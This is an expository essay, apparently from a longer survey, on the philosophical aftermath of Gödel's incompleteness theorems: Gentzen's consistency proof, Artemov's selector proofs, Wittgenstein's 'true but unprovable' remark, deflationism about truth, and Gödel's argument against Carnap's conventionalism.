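Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. He showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction in PA into another that is simpler in a certain sense. If this process cannot go on forever, no such proof exists.

Ordinary numbers are not enough to measure this kind of simplicity. Zach suggests thinking first about pairs of numbers, where one pair is smaller than another if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second number is smaller. So (1, 900) is smaller than (2, 3), and a decreasing sequence could run (2, 3), (2, 0), (1, 900), (1, 899) and so on. The second number can increase whenever the first decreases. But the first can decrease only finitely many times, and between those decreases the second can decrease only finitely many times, so the sequence must end.

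The pair (m, n) corresponds to the ordinal ω·m + n, and all the pairs together correspond to ω². Triples correspond to ω³, and a similar argument covers them. Sequences of any finite length correspond to ω^ω. Gentzen needed ε₀ ("epsilon-zero"), the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, like the ones for Goodstein sequences, and a program can compute which of two notations stands for the larger ordinal.

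Gentzen gave every proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀, and each simplification of a proof of a contradiction lowers the ordinal. His argument uses induction up to ε₀, which says that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. PA proves this principle up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Ackermann used the same principle in 1940 to show that the corrections in Hilbert's method eventually stop.

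Gentzen's proof is not circular. It uses induction along a much longer sequence than PA does, but only for simple properties that a program can check, while PA allows induction for every property expressible in its language. Gentzen called the principle "indisputable". The argument for pairs is easy to accept, but nobody has an equally short argument for ε₀, and Zach describes this step as the place where the infinite comes back in. Gentzen's proof gives a good reason to believe that PA is consistent, but it does not justify that belief using only the methods Hilbert started from.

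### Keeping part of the programme

Another response is to ask how much of mathematics has a finitary justification. In 1988 the American logician Stephen Simpson argued that a substantial part does. He relied on WKL₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves, for example, that every continuous function on a closed interval has a largest value. Harvey Friedman had shown that every Π1 sentence provable in WKL₀ is already provable in PRA. Someone who accepts only finitary methods can therefore use the infinite sets of WKL₀ to prove such sentences and trust the results.

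Simpson called this a partial realisation of Hilbert's programme. It leaves out some theorems from a first course in real analysis. For example, WKL₀ does not prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, and adding this as an axiom gives a system much stronger than PRA.

The computer scientist Dan Willard asked instead how weak a theory must be to prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, PA becomes inconsistent if we add an axiom stating that PA together with that same axiom is consistent. Willard found weak theories of arithmetic that remain consistent when an axiom of this kind is added. They use subtraction and division as their basic operations and do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Roughly, numbers in such a theory need not grow fast enough for the theory to reproduce the argument for D3.

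Willard's theories show the limits of the second theorem's scope, but they do not help Hilbert's programme. Each theory has the sentence expressing its own consistency as an axiom, so its one-line proof of that sentence is no evidence that the theory is consistent. The evidence comes from Willard's own proof of their consistency, which uses stronger assumptions.

### Detlefsen's objections

Detlefsen has also challenged von Neumann's argument directly, by denying that a notion of provability must satisfy the derivability conditions. In his view, a provable sentence could therefore have as good a claim as Con(T) to express the consistency of T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Hilbert would probably have rejected the unusual notions of provability that this requires. Rosser's notion supports the reply, because mathematicians combine proofs all the time, as D2 allows, and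 would not replace their notion of proof with one that might forbid it.

He has also defended a rule of proof that resembles one Hilbert proposed in 1931. Roughly, the rule allows one to conclude that A holds of every number if one has a finitary method that produces a proof of A(n) for each number n. PA has no such rule, so the second theorem might not rule out a consistency proof that uses it. Whether a doubter should trust the rule is much the same question that Artemov's work raises.

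### Artemov's argument

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, holds that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence to use for the consistency of PA because it is a stronger claim. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Artemov takes the consistency of PA to be the whole series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves every C(n), but it does not prove Con(PA), which is the single sentence "for every n, C(n)".

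Proving each C(n) separately is not enough, because we also need to know that a proof exists for every n. Artemov therefore asks for a selector proof, which is a program that produces a proof of C(n) in PA for any given n, together with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. He points out that mathematicians already prove many general facts this way. For example, to show that PA proves "if A, then not not A" for every sentence A, they explain how to write the proof for any given A.

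Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives a selector proof of the consistency of PA. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a proof in PA, the program finds a level that covers all its lines, then writes out a PA proof that every line is true at that level and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines. Artemov concludes that this refutes the common view that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, though he regards Gödel's mathematics as flawless.

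*Formalism 25* (2025) calls the result a possible way of escaping the consequences of the second theorem. Other work suggests that selector proofs are too easy to obtain. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if Con(T), then Con(W)". When W is T itself, the implication is "if Con(T), then Con(T)", which every theory proves.

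Grobner describes the simplest such program. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If n does not, the program writes out the check as a proof of C(n). If it does, the program extends that proof to a proof of C(n), since everything follows from a contradiction. T proves that the program always succeeds, whether or not T is consistent.

Artemov rejects this program as "pathological". In his view, a consistency proof must begin with an ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail if the theory were inconsistent. Formalising the argument in PA only shows that it uses no assumptions beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of the second theorem depends on an informal judgement, since it must exclude Rosser's notion of provability.

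That is a fair point about Rosser, but it leaves the ordinary argument as the only source of reassurance. Artemov's argument relies on induction for properties of every level of complexity, which is just what a person who doubts PA doubts. The step from "PA proves C(n)" to "n does not code a contradiction" doesn't help either, because if n did code a contradiction, PA would prove everything, including C(n).

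Gadsby's theorem also shows that a Π1 sentence has a selector proof in PA exactly when PA plus Con(PA) proves it in the usual way. So anyone who counts a selector proof as establishing the general statement has in effect already granted Con(PA). Artemov's claim that Con(PA) is too strong is doubtful too. He bases it on structures that satisfy PA's axioms but contain objects besides the ordinary numbers. By that standard, every general sentence of arithmetic, including Goldbach's conjecture, would claim more than mathematicians mean by it. Con(PA) is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when PA is consistent.

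Artemov is right that "a theory cannot prove its own consistency" is a loose summary of the theorem. But he also accepts that PA cannot prove, in his sense, that set theory is consistent, and Hilbert needed that kind of proof, in which weaker methods establish the consistency of stronger ones.

### Whether computer-checked mathematics revives the programme

The success of formal mathematics shows that Hilbert was right about the first half of his plan. Mathematicians can write their subject in exact theories, as he hoped, and programs such as Lean can check the results, including proofs that run to millions of lines.

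A proof checker shows that a theorem follows from the axioms but not that the axioms are consistent, and proving consistency was the second half of Hilbert's plan. In 1932 the American logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to Church's new logic. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that this logic was inconsistent, which meant that even a perfect proof checker for it would have accepted a proof of any statement.

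The second theorem applies to Lean's logic as it does to ZFC, so if that logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC with certain added axioms about very large sets is consistent. This is useful to people who already trust set theory, but it assumes more than ZFC, whereas Hilbert wanted to assume less than PA. Users of Lean trust its axioms because they find them plausible and because nobody has derived a contradiction from them.

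## Wittgenstein's objection to "true but unprovable"

Popular accounts of the first theorem often call the Gödel sentence "true but unprovable". Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the phrase because he thought that "true", said of a sentence in Russell's system, could only mean "proved in Russell's system". Logicians can defend the phrase with a short argument, but it assumes that the theory is consistent, and by the second theorem the theory does not prove its own consistency.

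### Why logicians call the Gödel sentence true

The Gödel sentence G of a theory T is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "no number codes a proof of G in T". If T is consistent, it does not prove G, so no number codes such a proof and G is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this assumes the provability formula Prov has its usual form, "some number passes this test".

If T contains PA, this reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". Deriving G then requires only Con(T), so someone who does not know whether T is consistent does not know whether G is true. For example, Q with the extra axiom 0 = S0 is inconsistent, so it proves its own Gödel sentence, which is false. For PA, most mathematicians accept Con(PA), and ZFC proves it. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose base an argument about minds and machines on a separate question, whether people can always see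 that a theory is consistent.

A theory can even refute a true Gödel sentence, as PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" does if PA is consistent.

### Truth is not definable in arithmetic

"True" here means true of the ordinary natural numbers, and Tarski showed how to define this exactly. An equation is true if its two sides have the same value. "Not A" is true if A is not true, "A and B" is true if A and B both are, and "for every x, A(x)" is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. Similar clauses cover "or", "if" and "there is". Tarski required a definition of truth to imply, for every sentence, an equivalence such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4".

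The language of arithmetic cannot express this definition, because the diagonal lemma would then produce a liar sentence. But it can express provability in any effectively axiomatised theory, so no such theory proves exactly the true arithmetical sentences.

The language of set theory can define arithmetical truth because it has variables for sets of sentences. Using that definition, ZFC proves all the truth equivalences for arithmetic. By the same argument as before, the language of set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences.

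### Structures in which the Gödel sentence is false

A consistent T does not prove G, so by Gödel's completeness theorem there is a structure in which all of T's axioms are true but G is false. In that structure, some object c satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of G". c cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these T proves that it does not code a proof of G. Logicians call a structure with such extra objects a non-standard model.

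If T contains PA, the extra objects all come after the ordinary numbers. PA proves that every number except 0 has a number just before it, so c − 1, c − 2 and so on exist, and none of them is an ordinary number. PA also proves that every number is even or odd, so either c or c − 1 has a half, which is also an extra object but lies infinitely far below c. The extra objects therefore fall into blocks, each ordered like the integers, with no first or last block.

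The object c satisfies the arithmetical definition of a code for a proof of G, but it does not decode into a finite list of sentences, as only ordinary numbers do. So the fact that G is false in this structure is no evidence that anyone could prove G. G is false there only because "for every number" covers more objects than it does in ordinary arithmetic.

Adding axioms cannot exclude such structures, because even the set of all true arithmetical sentences holds in some of them. So logicians who call G true must already understand which objects the ordinary numbers are, and a sceptic can ask where that understanding comes from.

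### Wittgenstein's remark

Wittgenstein wrote about the theorem in September 1937, and his editors published the passage in 1956, five years after his death, as an appendix to Part I of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. In section 8 he imagines someone who has constructed a sentence P in the language of *Principia Mathematica*, which he calls Russell's system. One can interpret P as "P is not provable in Russell's system". This person argues that P cannot be false, because it would then be provable. It cannot be provable either, because someone would then have proved that it is not provable. So P must be true but unprovable.

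Wittgenstein replies that we should ask "true in what system?", just as we ask "provable in what system?". In Russell's system, he says, "true" means proved there, and "false" means that the opposite has been proved there. Supposing that P is false therefore means supposing that not-P has been proved, and anyone who had such a proof would presumably stop interpreting P as "P is not provable". He says a proof of P would also make us give up that interpretation. If "false" has some other sense, a false sentence could still be provable in Russell's system, just as a losing position in chess may be a winning one in another game.

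Wittgenstein is more permissive in the preceding section, where he allows that a sentence in Russell's symbolism may be true although Russell's system does not prove it. But he takes this to mean that one can rightly assert it in another system. He draws a comparison with geometry, where some statements that follow from Euclid's axioms are false in other geometries.

One can use "true" to mean "provable in T", but the word then no longer obeys Tarski's usual clauses for "not" and "every". Suppose that T is 1-consistent and G is its Gödel sentence. Neither G nor not-G is provable, so neither would be "true", although the clause for "not" requires one of them to be. T also proves of each number that it does not code a proof of G, so each of these statements would be "true", but the general statement that no number codes a proof of G would not be.

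### The first readers

Most early reviewers thought Wittgenstein had misunderstood the theorem. *A Chalet on Mount Everest* (Matthíasson 2013) collects their judgments. Georg Kreisel, a logician who had attended Wittgenstein's lectures, called the arguments "wild" and, like Paul Bernays, complained that Wittgenstein ignored the assumption of consistency. In 1959 the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett wrote that the passages on consistency and on Gödel's theorem are "of poor quality or contain definite errors". Alan Ross Anderson accused Wittgenstein of avoiding the problem by equating truth with provability.

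Gödel read some of the remarks late in life. In 1972 he wrote of the incompleteness theorem, in a letter to the mathematician Karl Menger, that Wittgenstein "did not understand it (or pretended not to understand it)". Gödel thought Wittgenstein had treated a theorem in an uncontroversial part of mathematics as a kind of logical paradox.

The complaint about consistency is fair, and it matters most for Wittgenstein's suggestion that one could keep a proof of P and change the interpretation. Gödel's proof shows that if Russell's system proved P, it would also prove not-P. Giving up the English translation of P would not remove that contradiction, because the contradiction does not depend on the translation.

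Gödel's charge is less clear-cut, because the passage may not be about his proof. In *FOM posting-Wittgenstein?*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Steiner (2003) notes that the visitor's argument is neither Gödel's proof nor his theorem, although Gödel gave a similar argument in the introduction to his 1931 paper. Gödel's proof shows that P is independent if the system is consistent and meets his additional condition, and it does not use the notion of truth. So the theorem would hold even if Wittgenstein were right about "true".

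The mathematician R. L. Goodstein, who studied in Cambridge in the 1930s, remembered Wittgenstein as better informed than the published appendix suggests. Goodstein, known for sequences that PA cannot prove all end, reported that Wittgenstein saw at once, on hearing of Gödel's result, that number variables in a theory must also admit values that are not natural numbers. Goodstein still thought the appendix threw no light on Gödel's work.

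### Floyd and Putnam's defence

Goodstein's report became part of the best-known defence of the remark, Floyd and Putnam's *A Note on Wittgenstein's "Notorious Paragraph" About the Gödel Theorem* (2000). They argue that section 8 makes a correct and interesting claim about what would happen if someone proved not-P.

Suppose Russell's system is consistent and proves not-P. Then it proves that some number codes a proof of P. It also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this particular number does not code a proof of P. These theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers, so in every structure that satisfies the axioms, the formula for "x is a natural number" also holds of things that are not natural numbers. The translation of P as "P is not provable" relied on that formula, so Floyd and Putnam conclude that one should give up the translation.

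They also read Wittgenstein as separating what Gödel proved from a further claim about truth. Gödel proved that the system is inconsistent if it proves P and fails his additional condition if it proves not-P. The further claim, which they call metaphysical, is that there is a well-defined notion of mathematical truth for all the system's sentences and that some truths are undecided. On their reading, someone who calls P true and explains this by translating P into English has only repeated that P is unprovable.

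Critics have attacked the first part both as logic and as a reading of Wittgenstein. Bays (2003), in *Floyd, Putnam, Wittgenstein*, objects that if *Principia Mathematica* turned out to prove not-P, mathematicians would blame the axioms and change them rather than interpret arithmetic in non-standard models. Franzén (2003) points to the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which refutes its own Gödel sentence even though that sentence expresses its own unprovability in the same sense as PA's does. The translation depends on what the formulas mean for ordinary numbers, not on what the theory proves about them. These objections seem decisive, since logicians routinely interpret such sentences without first checking that the theory is sound.

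The defence is also doubtful as a reading of Wittgenstein. Matthíasson points out that section 8 mentions neither non-standard models nor the condition Gödel assumed in addition to consistency. In that section Wittgenstein also recommends giving up the translation if someone proves P, a case that Floyd and Putnam's argument does not cover. Their other main evidence is a 1938 paper by Alister Watson, who had discussed the theorem with Wittgenstein. But Watson uses the odd consequences of assuming not-P as a reason to regard P as true, which is nearly the opposite of the argument they find in Wittgenstein. *The Key Problems of KC* adds that their claim is compatible with mathematical realism, which Wittgenstein explicitly rejected.

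The second part of the defence is stronger. Franzén agrees that it would be a mistake to think Gödel's theorem shows that truth is well defined for every sentence of such a system, though he had never seen anyone make that mistake. But if we have a notion of truth for the language and assume that the theory is sound, it follows that some true sentences are independent of the theory. He thinks this conclusion need not be any more metaphysical than any other theorem.

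### Steiner's proof in set theory

Steiner shows how to prove the visitor's conclusion without relying on the word "true". He applies the argument to PA instead of *Principia Mathematica* and uses Tarski's definition of truth, which can be stated in ZFC. Since Wittgenstein would not accept that this defines truth, Steiner calls the defined property "shmuth" and the sentences that have it "shmue".

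ZFC proves that the axioms of PA are shmue and that the rules of inference preserve shmuth, so everything PA proves is shmue. It also proves that P is shmue if and only if PA does not prove P. If PA proved P, then P would be both shmue and not shmue. So PA does not prove P, and P is shmue. This argument does not depend on translating P into English.

Steiner thinks that even a follower of Wittgenstein who extends PA should add P and not its negation. PA proves each instance of P, meaning the statement for each particular number, so calling not-P true would violate the ordinary concept of truth. Steiner also rejects the comparison with chess, because he thinks PA and its extensions are related, more like ordinary chess and three-dimensional chess, where the rules of the first determine those of the second.

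A committed Wittgensteinian can reply that this is another proof in another system, which section 7 allows. But anyone who replies this way gives up most of what makes section 8 sound radical. If the ordinary use of "every" supports P rather than not-P before anyone chooses new axioms, then we cannot freely choose the answer to "true in what system?"

### Later readings

Floyd has since rejected the suggestion that she thinks Wittgenstein showed that the theorems have no philosophical interest. In *FOM posting-Wittgenstein?* (2003), she says that anyone who holds that philosophers have misconstrued the theorems also holds that the theorems are of tremendous significance.

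Scholars still disagree about what Wittgenstein was criticising. Kienzler and Sunday Grève (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Gödelian 'Incompleteness', Proofs and Mathematical Practice*, divide the literature into readings on which he questions Gödel's interpretation of the sentence, readings on which his view is compatible with Gödel's, and readings on which he attacks the proof itself. They say the last group is by far the largest and includes Bays and Steiner.

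They themselves propose that Wittgenstein was testing whether a statement such as "there is a sentence that is true but unprovable" has any use for people who accept nothing in mathematics without proof. Such people could accept P only by proving it, and then could no longer call it unprovable. On this view, Gödel was right to suspect that Wittgenstein was partly pretending not to understand. They also show that Wittgenstein took the text through three versions, so its omissions are hard to excuse as those of a rough private note.

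This reading fits the text better than Floyd and Putnam's, but the difficulty it attributes to Wittgenstein disappears once one specifies the theory in which a sentence is provable. ZFC proves the Gödel sentence of PA, which PA itself cannot prove if it is consistent. A mathematician can therefore accept the sentence because ZFC proves it and still call it unprovable in PA. *Wittgenstein's "notorious paragraph" about the Gödel Theorem* concludes that none of the proposed interpretations makes the remarks the "remarkable insight" Floyd and Putnam had suggested they were.

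### Whether truth adds anything to arithmetic

As Floyd and Putnam read Wittgenstein, calling P true adds nothing to P. Many philosophers hold a similar view about truth in general, called deflationism about truth. They hold that "it is true that snow is white" amounts to "snow is white", and that we need the word "true" only to endorse sentences we cannot repeat one by one, as in "everything she said is true". One can accept this view without accepting the deflationary reading of Gödel's theorems, and vice versa.

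Stewart Shapiro (1998) and Jeffrey Ketland (1999) used the incompleteness theorems against the view that truth has no content of its own. Ketland (2013) lays out the argument in *Reflective Adequacy and Conservativeness*. If the view is right, adding a theory of truth to PA should be conservative, meaning that it makes no new arithmetical sentences provable. But a good theory of truth should also let us prove that everything PA proves is true. That implies Con(PA), which PA does not prove if it is consistent, so no theory of truth can meet both demands.

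Heck gives a short, informal proof of Con(PA) from a theory of truth. Every axiom of PA is true, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so it is not a theorem, and PA is consistent.

How much of this we can prove depends on what we add to PA. The theories below all add a predicate, "true", that applies to sentences of arithmetic.

| Added to PA | New arithmetical theorems? |
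|---|---|
| the truth equivalences, one for each sentence | no |
| Tarski's clauses, without induction for "true" | no |
| Tarski's clauses and "every induction axiom of PA is true" | no |
| Tarski's clauses, with induction for "true" in simple formulas only | yes, including Con(PA) |
| Tarski's clauses and "a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if one of its parts is" | yes, including Con(PA) |
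| Tarski's clauses, with full induction for "true" | yes, including Con(PA) |

The first result is easy to prove. A proof uses only finitely many truth equivalences, say those for A and B. Replacing "x is true" throughout the proof with the arithmetical formula "x = ⌜A⌝ and A, or x = ⌜B⌝ and B" makes both equivalences provable in PA, so the whole proof becomes a proof in PA. But the truth equivalences are too weak to prove general facts, for example that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are.

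Tarski's clauses do give such general facts. *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (Enayat and Pakhomov, 2018) reports that Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan showed in 1981 that adding the clauses alone to PA is conservative, meaning that nothing new follows about numbers. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) proves that this still holds if one also adds the claim that all of PA's induction axioms are true.

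The missing step is from "the rules preserve truth" to "every theorem is true", and it uses induction on the number of lines in a proof. Without that induction, the step can fail in a non-standard model, which may contain an object that meets the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1 but has infinitely many lines. Its first line can be true and its last line false, but there need not be a first false line. Induction for "true" rules this out, because it implies that if any line is false, there is a first false line.

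Wcisło and Łełyk (2017), in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate*, proved that very little induction is needed, since it is enough to allow "true" in induction for formulas that search only up to a given limit. Enayat and Pakhomov then showed that the principle about long disjunctions, which does not mention induction, gives exactly the same theory.

### Field's and Tennant's replies

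Hartry Field, a deflationist about truth, replied to Shapiro that the new theorems come from induction, not from truth. Tarski's clauses add no new theorems of arithmetic by themselves. Field argued that we accept induction for any property of numbers, whatever words we use to describe it, so extending it to properties described using "true" reflects our understanding of numbers.

Induction alone does not add anything either. If we allow induction for a new predicate and assume nothing else about it, replacing the predicate with "x = x" throughout any proof gives a proof in PA. Con(PA) follows only from the combination, so the mathematics does not determine which part to credit.

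The result about long disjunctions is similarly ambiguous. The principle looks like part of what "true" and "or" mean, which favours Shapiro and Ketland. But Tarski's clauses already imply it for disjunctions of any particular length. They don't imply the general statement about all lengths, and Field can say that this statement is really a form of induction.

A deflationist can also deny that truth has to be conservative. Ketland mentions that Volker Halbach, who is sympathetic to deflationism, rejects this condition. Ketland also acknowledges that both demands are philosophical interpretations, and that the technical result is only that they conflict.

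Neil Tennant replied that one can argue for the Gödel sentence without using "true". He starts from a reflection principle, which states "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. If T proved G, then G would hold by reflection. But G is equivalent to "T does not prove G", so T would not prove G, which is a contradiction. T therefore does not prove G, and by the same equivalence G holds.

Franzén (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, objected that this derivation was already well known, and that the question was how to justify the reflection principle without invoking truth. T cannot justify it, because by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for sentences A that T already proves. Tennant (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, answered that reflection principles are new axioms that simply "become evident", a phrase he takes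 from Gödel.

Ketland and Tennant were partly arguing about different claims. In *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, Ketland (2005) denies ever having said that one needs a theory of truth to prove G. He says Con(PA) is enough, and that one might even accept Con(PA) for empirical reasons. His concern was how to justify "all theorems of PA are true". Tarski's clauses with full induction do this, but the resulting theory is as strong as ACA, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that goes far beyond PA plus Con(PA).

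Tennant therefore shows that calling G true does not commit anyone to a substantial theory of truth, but not that deflationists can explain why people who accept PA should also accept its reflection principles. Deflationists could say that accepting a theory already involves trusting what it proves, but this is a claim about rational commitment that does not follow from either incompleteness theorem.

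### Dummett on the meaning of "natural number"

Both Field's reply and the logicians' use of "true" rely on our understanding of "natural number". Dummett discussed this understanding in his 1963 paper *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem* and defended the idea, associated with Wittgenstein, that a word's meaning consists in how people use it.

The theorem seems to refute that idea. Suppose an exact description of how we use "natural number" would be an effectively axiomatised theory. That theory would also hold in non-standard models, and its Gödel sentence would be false in some of them. We recognise that the sentence is true, so we must know which structure we mean, and this knowledge goes beyond what our use of the words shows.

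Dummett replied that a mental grasp of the right structure explains nothing, because we can describe that structure only by using the notion in question. For example, we could describe the natural numbers as what we reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, but "finitely many" means "as many as some natural number". In a non-standard model, we reach the object c by adding 1 exactly c times, so the description excludes c only for people who already understand "finitely many".

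He concluded instead that no single theory describes our use of the word. As part of that use, we accept induction for every well-defined property of numbers. Once someone specifies a theory exactly, we can define new properties in terms of it, such as truth for its sentences. Applying induction to these properties lets us prove the theory's Gödel sentence, as it does with Tarski's clauses. Dummett called such a concept indefinitely extensible, because any exact description of the accepted grounds for statements about all numbers gives us a way to add new grounds. The vagueness concerns those grounds, not which objects are numbers.

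This account supports Field's view that induction for "true" belongs to our concept of number. It also corrects Wittgenstein while keeping his general approach, since truth can depend on mathematical practice without being the same as provability in one system.

A realist can ask why we always extend the practice by adding G and never not-G. Gödel, who believed that mathematical objects exist independently of us, could answer that G was already true of the numbers. Dummett can point out, as Steiner does, that the theory already proves every instance of G. That explains the choice for Π1 sentences, but not for more complicated ones, such as the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. No finite calculation could prove or refute that claim, so Dummett's view leaves open whether it must be true or false if no extension of our practice would ever settle it.

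## Gödel against Carnap on whether mathematics is convention

Wittgenstein's question "true in what system?" suggests that people settle what is true in mathematics when they choose a system. Rudolf Carnap developed this idea far more carefully. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Gödel attended the Circle's meetings and, according to Juliette Kennedy's *Gödel* (2006), learned his logic partly from Carnap. In August 1930 he told Carnap about the first theorem, twelve days before announcing it in Königsberg. From 1953 to 1959 Gödel worked on a paper arguing that Carnap was wrong about mathematics.

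### Carnap's free choice of rules

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap argued that people may choose any axioms and rules for their logic, provided they state them exactly. He called this the principle of tolerance and summed it up as "In logic, there are no morals". His "languages" include axioms and rules of inference, so modern logicians would call them theories.

Carnap built two example languages. Language I is close to primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) and suits people who distrust infinite sets. Language II covers classical mathematics, including the real numbers. He thought it made no sense to ask which is correct, only which is more useful for a given purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* traces this view to his earlier work on geometry, where Euclidean and non-Euclidean systems exist side by side.

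Carnap called a mathematical sentence analytic if it holds because of the rules alone. He defined the content of a sentence as the set of its non-analytic consequences, so an analytic sentence has no content. For example, "5 + 7 = 12" lets us go from "there are five apples in the bowl and seven on the table" to "there are twelve apples", but only the sentences about apples describe the world and have content.

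### How Carnap dealt with incompleteness

If a sentence were analytic (true because of the rules) only when it was provable from them, the Gödel sentence of a consistent theory would not be analytic. Carnap saw this and distinguished what people can prove in finitely many steps from what follows from the rules in a wider sense.

For Language I, Carnap added a rule, now called the ω-rule, that derives "for every n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Nobody can write out such a derivation, but with this rule every true sentence of arithmetic follows, including the Gödel sentence, because the theory already proves each of its instances. For Language II, Carnap followed a suggestion in a 1932 letter from Gödel and defined "analytic" in a way very close to Tarski's definition of truth. He then showed that the Gödel sentence of Language II is analytic but not provable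 in that language.

Carnap also showed, by an argument like Tarski's, that a consistent theory cannot define "analytic" for its own sentences, so the definition requires a richer theory. In the English edition of 1937, which restored sections he had cut for lack of space, he concludes that mathematics "requires an infinite series of ever richer languages".

The same is true of definitions. Suppose we number all the definitions of functions in some theory T. Let k(n) be one more than the value at n of the function given by definition n, or 0 if there is no definition n. Then k differs from every function that T defines, so T cannot define k, but a richer theory can.

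Carnap accepted that no single theory covers all of mathematics, and he held that each step to a richer theory is another choice.

Tennant (2008), in *Carnap, Gödel, and the Analyticity of Arithmetic*, rejects Michael Friedman's claim that Carnap missed the impact of the first theorem, and the text of Carnap's book supports Tennant. A better question is whether analytic sentences, as Carnap defined them, still hold because of the rules alone. Koellner (2022), in *Carnap on the Foundations of Logic and Mathematics*, points out that asking whether an arithmetical sentence is analytic in Language I amounts to asking whether it is true. Carnap's definition therefore does not turn questions about numbers into easier questions about symbols.

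Koellner also objects that Carnap adjusted his definitions to get the result he wanted. Carnap proposed that words are logical if the rules settle every sentence built from them alone. The first theorem shows that the ordinary rules of *Principia Mathematica* alone leave some sentences about numbers unsettled. Under those rules, "for every number" counts as a descriptive term, like "red", as Carnap noted.

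Awodey (2017) replies that a common objection to Carnap based on incompleteness confuses two senses in which rules can settle a sentence. Carnap's sense does not require a finite proof, so rules that include the ω-rule settle every arithmetical sentence. This answers the charge that his definition fails, but not Koellner's complaint, because Carnap gave no independent reason for choosing the stronger rules.

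### Gödel's argument

Gödel wrote "Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?" for a volume of essays on Carnap but withdrew it after six drafts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, it was on a list he headed "What I could publish", and it appeared in 1995, after his death.

Gödel argued against the view that the rules of language make mathematical sentences true "no matter what the facts are". In one draft, *Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?, II*, he says its supporters wanted to reconcile strict empiricism with the certainty of mathematics, which does not seem to rest on experience. His argument has five steps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics* presents it with long quotations.

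1. Suppose that mathematics consists of conventions about symbols and that these have no content.
2. Conventions have no content only if they add no empirical claims of their own. When engineers combine them with the laws of elasticity, for example, the result must not be a false prediction of how much weight a bridge can carry.
3. Inconsistent rules imply every sentence, including every false prediction about bridges. To show that the conventions have no content, one must therefore show that they are consistent.
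4. By the second theorem, if the conventions are consistent and include enough arithmetic, a proof of their consistency needs mathematics that they do not supply.
5. This further mathematics is either another set of conventions, which raises the same problem again, or something we know in another way. So nobody can show that mathematics is only convention without relying on mathematics that they have not shown to be convention.

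Gödel mentioned one way out, which is to believe the rules are consistent because nobody has found a contradiction. Carnap could accept this as a practical attitude. But mathematics would then rest partly on experience, and Carnap's view was meant to explain why it doesn't depend on experience.

### Whether the argument needs a proof of consistency

Steve Awodey and A. W. Carus reply that step 3 requires too much, because conventions must be consistent to have no content, but nobody has to prove that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this reply and adds that Carnap never claimed certainty. He proved Language II consistent but wrote that the proof gives "no absolute certainty", because it uses stronger methods than Language II has. If a system turned out to be inconsistent, he would have changed its axioms. Solomon (1995), in *Tolerance and Metalanguages in Carnap's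 Logical Syntax of Language*, makes a similar point against Friedman. If Carnap needed richer theories only to describe a system, and not to justify it, he did not need a definition of "analytic" strong enough to prove consistency.

Michael Potter and Yemima Ben-Menahem side with Gödel and hold that tolerance does require provable consistency. The reply on Carnap's behalf, that it does not, seems right, because rules can be harmless even if no one has shown that they are. But this reply weakens Carnap's position. Someone who says that mathematics has no content now relies on an unproved belief that its rules are consistent, and Gödel can ask what kind of belief this is.

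Warren Goldfarb and Thomas Ricketts question step 2. As they read Carnap, the rules of a language determine which of its sentences are empirical, so there are no facts outside every language for mathematical conventions to get wrong. Eklund (2012), in *Multitude, Tolerance and Language-Transcendence*, finds no evidence that Carnap rejected such facts. Even if he did, the reply weakens the claim that mathematics has no content. The claim would then describe only how a certain language classifies its sentences, and another language could classify them differently. The reply also leaves the worry about the bridge, since engineers with inconsistent rules could derive any load they liked, whatever they called their sentences.

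Tennant questions how Carnap's defenders diagnose Gödel's criticism, although he defends Carnap against Friedman.

### Whether consistency is a matter of choice

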